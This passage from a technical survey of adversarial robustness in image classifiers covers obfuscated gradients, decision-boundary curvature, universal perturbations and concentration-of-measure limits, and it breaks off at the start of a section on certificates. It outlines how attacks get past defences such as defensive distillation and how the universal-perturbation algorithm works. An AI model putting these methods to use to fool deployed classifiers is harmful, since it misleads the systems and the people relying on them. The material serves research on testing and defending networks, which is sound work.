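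More passes can only lower an estimated curve, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save time when comparing a new network with an established one. If the new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the established network's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one without further testing, since its curve would still be lower after 12,000 passes. This does not prove that the new network is less robust, because both curves are upper bounds and a stronger attack might lower the established network's curve below the new one's.

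### When attacks fail

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this when they trained a network further on images made by the fast gradient sign method. The gain in robustness looked larger when they measured it with that method than when they used DeepFool. A loss of robustness after the first round of training also did not appear in the fast gradient sign measurements.

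Attacks fail on some networks because the gradients are useless. The cross-entropy loss is especially prone to this. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weight for the correct class is p − 1, where p is its softmax probability, and the weight for each other class is that class's softmax probability. If p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, all the weights become zero, and the attack has no direction to follow, however near the boundary is.

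Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can make an attack fail by causing its gradients to round to zero, even though this changes no label and moves no boundary. Defensive distillation, an early defence, did this indirectly by training a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then removing the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average in such a network, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary one. Older attacks failed because their gradients had rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by the constant again would restore the gradients, and attacks that work with the logits directly avoid the problem.

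Croce and Hein showed the same failure on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Projected gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while the full AutoAttack left 40.22%. The cross-entropy attack became much more effective when they divided the logits by a constant. AutoAttack also uses a second loss, which subtracts the largest other logit from the correct class's logit and divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Rescaling the logits therefore doesn't change this loss. On another network, robust accuracy was 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and zero with the second loss.

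Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the general problem its name. They examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three forms:

- shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that has no usable derivative;
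- stochastic gradients, which vary at random because the defence randomises the network or its input;
- exploding or vanishing gradients, which often come from feeding a network's output back into it many times.

An attacker can work around each of these obstacles. If a step has no usable derivative, the attack runs the real network on the forward pass and substitutes an approximate gradient for that step on the backward pass. If the network is randomised, the attack averages the gradient over many runs. Minimum-norm attacks are poorly suited to randomised networks because the adversarial examples they find lie almost on the boundary, where the next random variation can restore the correct label.

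One way to detect a failing attack is to compare white-box attacks, which use the network's weights and gradients, with black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that if black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, this strongly suggests obfuscated gradients. One network in Croce and Hein's study fits this pattern. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.28%. FAB, which relies on gradients, did not lower it, but Square Attack, which does not, reduced it to 20.44%. The network's creators had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

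Another check is to remove the limit on how much an attack may change an image. The attack could then replace the image with a picture of something else, so it should always succeed if it works properly. Cinà and colleagues recorded this success rate for every implementation. One version of a boundary attack changed the labels of only 38% of CIFAR-10 images, which shows that the attack was failing, not that the networks were robust.

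Passing such checks does not prove that an attack is reliable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a common list of five warning signs and concluded that some defences obfuscate gradients without showing them. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their pool of attacks. All of the attacks use gradients, so they can all fail together on a network that hides its gradients, and the optimality index would not reveal the failure.

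Only a lower bound on the distances can show that an attack's estimates are close to the true distances. For one handwritten-digit network in Croce and Hein's study, AutoAttack left 93.96% of images correctly classified when perturbations were limited to an l-infinity size of 0.3, and a proof guaranteed that at least 93.32% would withstand any such perturbation. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures.

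## The shape of the boundary near ordinary inputs

A path can connect two photographs without leaving their classification region, yet an attack can move either photograph out of that region with a change too faint to see. Both are possible because the path and the attack go in different directions. In a space with many dimensions, the boundary can be very close to an image in a few directions and very far away in almost all the others.

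### The distance along a random line

Suppose the boundary near an image x is flat and lies at distance r, and let n be the unit vector pointing from x straight towards the boundary. A step of length t along a unit vector v moves the image towards the boundary by t·cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and n. The line through x along v therefore crosses the boundary at distance r/|cos θ| from x, either ahead of x or behind it.

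If v is random, cos θ is usually tiny. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has the same distribution as one of these coordinates, because all directions are equally likely. For large d, this distribution is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. Half of random directions have |cos θ| below 0.67/√d, so the median distance to the crossing is r√d/0.67. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, this is about 575r.

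Random noise therefore seldom changes the label. Noise of length 100r crosses the flat boundary only if cos θ is at least 0.01. That threshold is 3.9 standard deviations above zero, and about one draw in 19,000 reaches it. Even if all 999 rival classes in ImageNet had a flat boundary at distance r, the chance of crossing any of them would be at most about 5%. An attacker who knows n can reach the boundary with a perturbation of length r.

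A classifier can have a flat boundary close to every image and still make no errors. In *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) give the example of two classes, images with a vertical stripe and images with a horizontal stripe. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels, without using the stripes. But every image is then only a√d from the boundary, where d is the number of pixels, so a faint change in brightness flips the label. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that deep networks also rely on such faint cues, where people would look at the stripe.

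### How flat the boundary has to be

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) generalizes the estimate for random lines to random subspaces of m dimensions. It considers the smallest perturbation within the subspace that changes the label. If the boundary is flat, only movement along the part of n that lies in the subspace brings the input closer to the boundary. That part has length about √(m/d), so the perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the minimal one. Setting m = 1 gives the random line, and m = d gives the minimal perturbation. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the minimum.

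For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues prove the same rule, up to constant factors and with high probability, if the boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness by fitting balls into the regions on both sides of the boundary between two classes. At each boundary point they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere. The condition is

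κr ≤ 0.2m/(ζd),

where ζ is at least 1 and depends on m and on the probability required. For m above about 250 it is close to 1.

The factor m/d comes from how far the perturbation must extend. A boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R) over a sideways distance t. When t = r√(ζd/m), the condition keeps this departure below a tenth of r, so the estimate for a flat boundary remains roughly right.

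The condition is very strict for a single random line: with 150,528 coordinates, the radius of curvature must be at least 750,000 times the boundary distance, even before allowing for ζ. Fawzi and colleagues could not check this directly, because κ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional cross-sections, in which the boundary looked nearly flat except at corners where a third class meets the other two. These corners do not violate the condition, because it applies to each pair of classes separately.

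The rule itself is easier to test. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on four networks, using 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image, with m between d/4 and d/100. The measured perturbations were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as the rule predicts. They also tried a subspace that was not fully random, built from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network label a photograph "pineapple". None of these tests covered a single direction on a large photograph, so the factor of 575 for that case is still an estimate from the flat model.

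### Curvature, direction by direction

The number κ describes the sharpest bend anywhere on a boundary. Principal curvatures describe how the boundary bends at one point, in each direction. At a point z on a smooth boundary, take the plane that contains the normal and some tangent direction v. This plane cuts the boundary in a curve, and the curvature along v is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at z. In symbols it is

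vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where F is the difference between the two logits and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first principal direction is the tangent direction with the largest curvature, the second has the largest curvature among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. There are d − 1 of them, and the curvatures along them are the principal curvatures.

The sign of the curvature flips if the two logits in F change places. With the rival's logit first, the curvature is positive where the boundary wraps around the image and negative where it bulges towards the image. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) both use this convention. The κ of the 2016 theorem has no sign, because it measures the tighter bend on either side.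 Fawzi and colleagues (2018) put the image's own logit first in F but set the sign according to where the image lies. Their results agree with those of Paiton and colleagues if positive again means wrapping around the image.

Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. Each point has 3,071 principal curvatures, and the large majority were close to zero. The boundary was clearly curved in a few directions, positively in some and negatively in others, with a bias towards negative curvature. The same bias appeared in networks trained on ImageNet.

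Some of this bias may come from measuring curvature at the boundary point nearest the image. Paiton and colleagues note that the boundary can wrap around the image there only if its radius of curvature exceeds its distance from the image, since a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer. Negative curvature, where the boundary bulges towards the image, has no such limit, and these bulges are likely to contain the nearest point.

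### Curved directions that images share

Fawzi and colleagues next asked whether the boundary curves along different directions near different images. They collected the directions along which it curves most near 100 training images and extracted the main shared directions. The boundary near 1,000 new images was also much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Viewed as images, these directions look like small patches of stripes, similar to edge-detecting filters.

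The first 200 common directions span a subspace S. The table gives the length of a perturbation's projection onto S as a fraction of the perturbation's length.

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Brightness gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The random value follows from the dimensions alone, since √(200/3,072) is 0.255. Adversarial perturbations lie much more in S than random ones do, and random noise inside S changed far more labels than noise of the same size perpendicular to it. The brightness gradient approximates the effect of shifting the image slightly, and a good classifier should ignore such a shift.

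The difference between two images has an even smaller component in S than random noise does. A straight line between two images therefore mostly avoids the directions in which the network is sensitive. This helps explain why nearly straight paths can stay inside a region even though its boundary is so close.

Adversarial perturbations overlap with S even though the minimal perturbation for an image is perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches, while the principal directions there are tangent to it. The perturbation for one image must therefore overlap with the curved directions of other images. This may be because curvature measures how fast the normal turns. If boundaries tend to bend in the same few directions, their normals also turn towards those directions, and the minimal perturbations point along the normals.

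### One perturbation for most images

If different images share sensitive directions, a single perturbation might change the labels of many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that this is possible for most photographs. A universal perturbation is one fixed vector that changes the label of most images when added to them. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images, starting with a vector v of zero:

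1. If adding v already changes the label of an image, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to estimate the smallest further change that takes the image plus v across the boundary, and add this change to v.
3. If v is now longer than the allowed size, move it to the nearest vector within that size.

The algorithm repeats these passes until v changes enough labels. With 10,000 training images and the l2 norm of v limited to 2,000 (about 4% of the norm of an average photograph), the vectors changed the labels of 82% to 90% of 50,000 new photographs across six ImageNet networks. With the l-infinity norm limited to 10 grey levels instead, the range was 78% to 94%. Random vectors of l2 norm 2,000 changed only 10% of labels on CaffeNet.

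The universal perturbations mostly pushed images towards a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels have especially large regions, but did not measure them. A perturbation computed for one network often worked on others. The l-infinity perturbation for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first explain why one vector can change the labels of many images by treating the boundary near each image as flat. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single vector would do much better than random noise. They therefore collected the minimal perturbations of many images and found that most lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of norm 2,000 from the 100 leading dimensions changed nearly 38% of labels, well above the 10% for random noise but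 far below the rate for vectors their algorithm finds.

Another weakness of the flat model is that a line through an image can cross the boundary either ahead of the image or behind it, but not both. With two balanced classes and a linear classifier, one fixed vector can therefore flip only half the images, because it pushes the other half away from the boundary. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that when the boundary's normals lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, a vector of length proportional to √m flips most images if its sign can be chosen separately for each image. They consider this result too weak to account for deep networks, whose normals spread over more dimensions than there are classes.

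Where the boundary has positive curvature, a step can reach it with either sign. Suppose that in some plane the boundary is a circle of radius 100r that encloses the image, where r is the shortest distance from the image to the boundary. A step at right angles to the shortest route reaches the circle after √(2·100 − 1)·r, or about 14r, in either direction. If the boundary were flat, a step at right angles would never reach it.

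Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Measure lengths in units of r, and suppose that there is an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary wraps around nearly every image with curvature of at least κ, in most directions. Some vector in the subspace of length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

then changes the label of all but a share δ of the images, apart from a further small share for the directions that do not satisfy the assumption. The second term is, up to a constant factor, the sideways distance to the circle. The first allows for vectors that point slightly away from the boundary, and it shrinks as m grows. Neither term depends on d.

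To test the theorem, they averaged the second-derivative matrices at the boundary points of 100 CIFAR-10 images and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. They drew random vectors from this subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise fools LeNet on most images. Adding these vectors to new images changed nearly 85% of the labels. The 2016 algorithm does about as well but needs at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels, so curvature seems to matter in addition to the shared orientation of the boundaries.

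This is consistent with the bias towards negative curvature, because that bias concerns all the principal curvatures at a point taken together, while a universal perturbation needs only a few shared directions with positive curvature. A subspace of such directions contains many universal perturbations, so training a network on some of them leaves others that still work. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images with universal perturbations, a new perturbation still changed 76% of labels, down from 94%, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

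### Many close directions around one image

Paiton and colleagues looked for many directions in which the boundary is close to the same image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed the label, then the smallest one perpendicular to the first, then the smallest one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 perturbations. The search is greedy, taking the best direction available at each step and never revising earlier choices.

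The search keeps pixel values in range and perturbations perpendicular at the same time. Some earlier studies built perpendicular directions first and then clipped out-of-range pixel values, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one such procedure on 100 images of digits, no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular.

The table shows, for two ResNet-50 networks, how many of the 100 images have the boundary within a given l2 distance along the first and tenth directions. The counts are calculated from the networks' reported accuracies.

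| Distance | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The distances kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly. The perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction in the ordinary network, but became noticeable at about the twentieth in the adversarially trained one. A much larger network, WideResNet-70, gave similar results. How a network was trained affected the results far more than its design did.

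This pattern requires curved boundaries. An affine classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around an image, all flat, and a direction perpendicular to all nine normals never reaches any of them. Ignoring pixel limits, the greedy search would therefore find at most nine directions, so the other 41 exist because the boundaries curve.

To see what happens between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace that the perturbations span and searched for the boundary along each. The distances again increased smoothly as they added dimensions. In a few cases, the boundary was much farther between the 50 directions than along them.

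They conclude that two earlier explanations of adversarial examples are wrong: Szegedy and colleagues' guess that the misclassified images lie in isolated pockets, and Yu and colleagues' explanation that the boundary has sharp protrusions that reach towards images. A sharp protrusion would bring the boundary close in one direction but leave it far away in neighbouring ones, which does not fit a smooth increase in distance over 50 dimensions. The evidence against pockets is less direct. The search locates where the label changes but does not measure how far the new label extends beyond that point, so a large region and a thin layer would give the same result. The long unbroken stretches of wrong labels that Goodfellow and colleagues found are better evidence against pockets.

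The search may also undercount the close directions, because all its distances are upper bounds and its greedy choices can miss some directions. With a single flat boundary, it would take the normal first and then find nothing else. Yet one can choose 50 mutually perpendicular directions that each make the same angle with the normal, and the boundary lies within about √50, or 7, times r along every one of them.

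Paiton and colleagues may also have underestimated the average distance to the boundary. When sampling between the chosen directions, they counted only crossings within the permitted pixel range, which in some subspaces excluded up to 60% of directions for the ordinary networks. The excluded crossings are probably the more distant ones. The study also covers only 100 photographs and 500 images of digits, and for the digits the search usually found fewer than 30 directions. Finally, 50 dimensions are a small part of the input space's 3,072, so a random direction typically has only about 13% of its length in such a subspace. This is why the close boundary there does not make the network sensitive to ordinary noise.

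### Measuring curvature again

The same study measured curvature with a new formula. Near a boundary point, one coordinate of the boundary is a function g of the other d − 1. With ∇g as the gradient of g and G as its matrix of second derivatives, the principal curvatures are, up to sign, the eigenvalues of

(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹G / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²).

Earlier formulas instead remove the component of H along the normal and divide the result by the length of the gradient. Paiton and colleagues compared the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. Their own formula was correct to about 14 decimal places, and they describe two older ones as incorrect.

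The verdict is too harsh on the formula from Poole and colleagues. A sphere of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions has nine curvatures, all equal to 10, and the formula's average error was 1, exactly what nine correct values and one extra zero would give. The zero belongs to the normal direction and can be discarded. The other formula is faulty because it does not scale the gradient to length 1 before removing the normal component, so some of that component can remain and distort the result. The 2018 study by Fawzi and colleagues prints the formula in this form, so the study's exact curvature values are uncertain. Its finding of a negative bias has independent support from Paiton and colleagues, who also found that the average curvature near images tends to be negative in ordinary networks.

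The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat facets and bends only at the creases between them, so Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in networks they trained with a smooth activation function. They used 50 images and ten directions for each. Every boundary point they measured had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary was more strongly curved within the subspaces from the greedy search than within random ones, which is consistent with the earlier link between curvature and sensitivity.

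Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. The effect was stronger near the images than at boundary points between two test images, and weaker in random subspaces. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss as a function of the input, which is related to the curvature of the boundary but different from it.

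Adversarial training also changed which classes lie nearby. The wrong labels among the 50 directions became more varied for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 (all except birds and ships), but for only six in the WideResNet-70. Paiton and colleagues interpret this to mean that the classes nearest to an image are less often the ones that resemble it.

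## Limits on the distance that hold for any classifier

The curves and orientation of a trained network's boundary help explain why photographs lie so close to it, and a different classifier might keep its boundary farther away. For some kinds of data, however, no classifier can, because of how volume behaves in many dimensions.

### Concentration of measure

Suppose we enlarge the northern hemisphere of a sphere of radius 1 to include every point on the surface within 0.1 of it. In three dimensions, the enlarged hemisphere covers 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, it covers about 99%, and enlarging it by 0.2 instead leaves out less than 0.001% of the surface.

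A random point's height above the equator is one coordinate of a random unit vector, so its typical size is about 1/√500, or 0.045, as with the random directions around an image. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, and the enlarged hemisphere covers most of the band's southern half.

Other sets grow at least as fast. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, the set that grows least, among all sets covering a given share of the surface, is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, combine this with a bound for the hemisphere. If a set covers at least half of the unit sphere in d dimensions, the points farther than ε from it cover at most

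√(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2)

of the surface. This effect, known as concentration of measure, puts almost every point close to any set of moderate size, whatever the set's shape.

### From rare errors to nearby errors

Suppose that every point on the unit sphere in d dimensions belongs to one class, and a classifier mislabels 1% of them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), use the isoperimetric inequality to show how far a typical point can be from the nearest error. The average distance is greatest when the errors form a cap. A random point's height above the equator is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so a cap containing the top 1% starts at a height of 2.33/√d. The average distance from a random point to the cap is therefore also about 2.33/√d,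 or 0.10 when d = 500. By comparison, two random points are about √2, or 1.41, apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes.

For a classifier with accuracy p on the sphere, the limit is of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. The limit rises slowly as the classifier improves. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million roughly doubles it, from 0.10 to 0.21. The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors on the sphere.

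### Two concentric spheres

To compare trained networks with this limit, Gilmer and colleagues built a dataset from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Points on the sphere of radius 1 form one class, and those on the sphere of radius 1.3 form the other. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) observes that the classes are perfectly separable. A boundary at radius 1.15 would make no errors and would lie 0.15 from every data point.

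Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, half from each sphere. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so its true class never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors contradict the idea that adversarial examples always lie away from the data.

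The network made no errors on ten million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below about three in ten million, at 95% confidence. At that rate the limit on the average distance would be 0.22, and at lower rates it would be higher, so this network's errors were somewhat closer than they had to be. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets of different sizes. While the networks made enough errors to measure, the average distance stayed close to the limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters behaved much like a network with one hidden layer.

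The one-layer network shows how such rare errors can arise. Its units square their inputs, so after a suitable rotation its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The network classifies every point correctly if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all its coefficients were in this range. After training on one million, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range (the paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another). A random point has a small component along every axis, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients.

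The region inside an ellipsoid is convex and the region outside it is connected, so this is another example, like linear classifiers, where errors can be close to typical points even though the regions have simple shapes.

The number of dimensions strongly affected the results. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the ReLU network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, although some may have remained. With 100 dimensions, the average distance was about 0.7.

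### Data spread over a cube

Even a perfect classifier has a decision boundary. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes the distance to a misclassified input from the distance to a change of label. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues concerns misclassified inputs, while Shafahi and colleagues bound the distance from a correctly classified input to one that receives any other label.

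They consider images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which fill a cube. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, where a uniform spread has density 1. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, a random image from the class is either misclassified or within l2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

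The proof uses the fact that inputs with some other label fill at least half of the cube. Enlarging this set to include every point within ε of it leaves only a tiny volume of safe inputs. The class has density at most U, so the probability that one of its images is safe is at most U times that volume.

For a uniform class, U is 1, and at least 99.97% of its images are misclassified or lie within l2 distance 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently. For comparison, opposite corners of the 3,072-dimensional cube of CIFAR-10 images are 55 apart. A similar theorem for the l0 norm implies that 99.9% of images in a uniform class are misclassified or can be moved to another label by changing 150 of the 3,072 coordinates.

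The bound for the l-infinity norm has the same formula as the l2 bound, but for a change of 8/255 the formula gives a negative number, so the bound is uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match the bound, so a better proof could not improve it much in general.

None of these results assumes that the classification regions are connected. The classifier can divide the cube into any measurable sets, with any number of connected pieces per label. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of inequality to a narrower case, convolutional networks with random weights.

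### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the limit on density with the assumption that a generator produces each image from a list of k random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The theorem requires the generator to be smooth. In the simplest version, this means that moving the list by a distance s changes the image by at most Ls, for some constant L.

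The proof works with the lists. Each label corresponds to a set of lists, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that under a normal distribution the sets that grow least are half-spaces. If no label has a probability above one half, the share of lists within distance s of a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−s²/2).

With s = 2, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of another generated image with a different label. If L is 1 and a typical image has norm √k, this distance is 20% of the norm for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

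A classifier can reach the theoretical limit only if its regions are simple in the space of lists. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi compare two half-spaces with a checkerboard of unit cells with alternating labels. With k = 100, about 4% of lists lie within 0.05 of the other label for the half-spaces, compared with at least 99% for the checkerboard. They conclude that classifiers with many disconnected regions are more vulnerable, but the checkerboard is vulnerable because its cells are small. Thin tubes could join all the cells of one label into a connected region while hardly changing the distances.

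A generator with k = 100, trained on CIFAR-10, was used to compare the limit with real classifiers. For at least a quarter of its images, the limit on the perturbation needed to change the class was 10% of the average image norm. In practice, a perturbation of at most 0.02% was enough for a quarter of images with an ordinary network, and 0.2% with an adversarially trained one. On photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36%, compared with 1.4% for the best network. These networks are far more vulnerable than the theorem requires. Part of the gap may come from the estimate of smoothness, since on CIFAR-10 the limit in the space of lists was only about four to six times the measured distances.

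### Data that escape the limits

Natural images are not spread evenly through the cube, and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is very sensitive to this. Suppose a class evenly filled a smaller cube spanning half the range of each of the 3,072 coordinates. U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4, although the two most distant images in the class would be only 27.7 apart. Real classes are likely to fill even less of the cube, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

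If images lie on a surface with no volume, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the data some volume, and then applying the theorem to the noisy images. U is then finite, but with faint noise it can still be far too large for the bound to be useful.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding dimensions does not by itself make a problem harder. If each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the l2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, and so does the image's norm. They compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 coordinates. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U.

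Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a classifier can be robust to l2 changes of size ε on all but a small share of inputs only if at least one class is concentrated. A class is concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which is strongest when the data spread widely.

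Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated on the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if the classes' small sets are also well separated, meaning that little of any class lies within 2ε of another class's set. Their classifier assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except where these regions overlap.

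Their example is on the sphere, where the other theorems seemed most discouraging. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, with its distance from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The first class is so dense near the pole that the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes, and a change of 0.01 can flip only the outer tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second. The theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for finding one.

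The theorems should also apply to a person sorting photographs, since that person is a classifier, yet people rarely notice the perturbations that fool networks. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi conclude that if only large changes can fool people, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very large k. Their own limits do not conflict with human vision, because a perturbation of 10% of an image's norm may not look small to a person. Human robustness is therefore evidence against applying the strictest limits to photographs, but the theorems remain valid.

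### Measuring the effect on real images

Zhao thinks the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, and measurements on image datasets support this. The measurements rely on a general theorem. If a classifier has error rate α, the share of inputs within ε of an error is at least the smallest share that any set of probability α covers after being enlarged by ε. Finding a set that grows slowly when enlarged therefore gives an upper bound on the vulnerability that concentration of measure makes unavoidable.

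*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searched for such sets by drawing boxes around dense clusters of images and treating everything outside them as errors. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) instead used half-spaces that cut across directions in which the images vary widely. The table gives the share of test images in the enlarged error set.

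| Images | Target error rate | l-infinity size | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their sets with an adversarially trained network of the time. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 53% of images, while a set with a similar error rate expanded to cover only 29% of them. On digits the figures were 10.7% and 8.3%, so they thought the digit network was close to the best possible. The half-space results overturn this conclusion. Gilmer and colleagues had already found a half-space that contained 1% of digits and lay at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3.

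However, these slow-growing sets don't resemble the errors of real networks. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give an example with two classes, each forming a normally distributed cluster. The slowest-growing set is the end of one cluster farthest from the other, which contains the images that are easiest to classify. Real networks make more of their errors on ambiguous images.

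Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to sets of images whose labels people find uncertain. They measured uncertainty with a collection of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, and required the error set to be about as uncertain as the images that the best robust networks misclassified. For a classifier with an 8% error rate, under l-infinity changes of 8/255, this restriction lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

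That network had 26 percentage points of vulnerability beyond its ordinary errors. Concentration of measure alone accounts for about 2 of these points, and the ambiguous labels raise the total to about 10. Both figures could be too high, because a better search might find sets that grow more slowly. The remaining gap could also be larger because the 66% reflects only the failures that attacks found. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether a nearby boundary exists from whether a particular attack can reach it.

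## Proving that no boundary lies within a radius

A certificate is a proof, based on the network itself, that no input within a certain radius of x has a different label. This radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, and an attack supplies an upper bound. The limits from concentration of measure cannot show how far the boundary is from a particular photograph in a particular network, because they apply to every classifier.

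Take a network with a single input x, in which class 1 leads class 2 by

F(x) = 3 − x − 2·max(0, x − 1).

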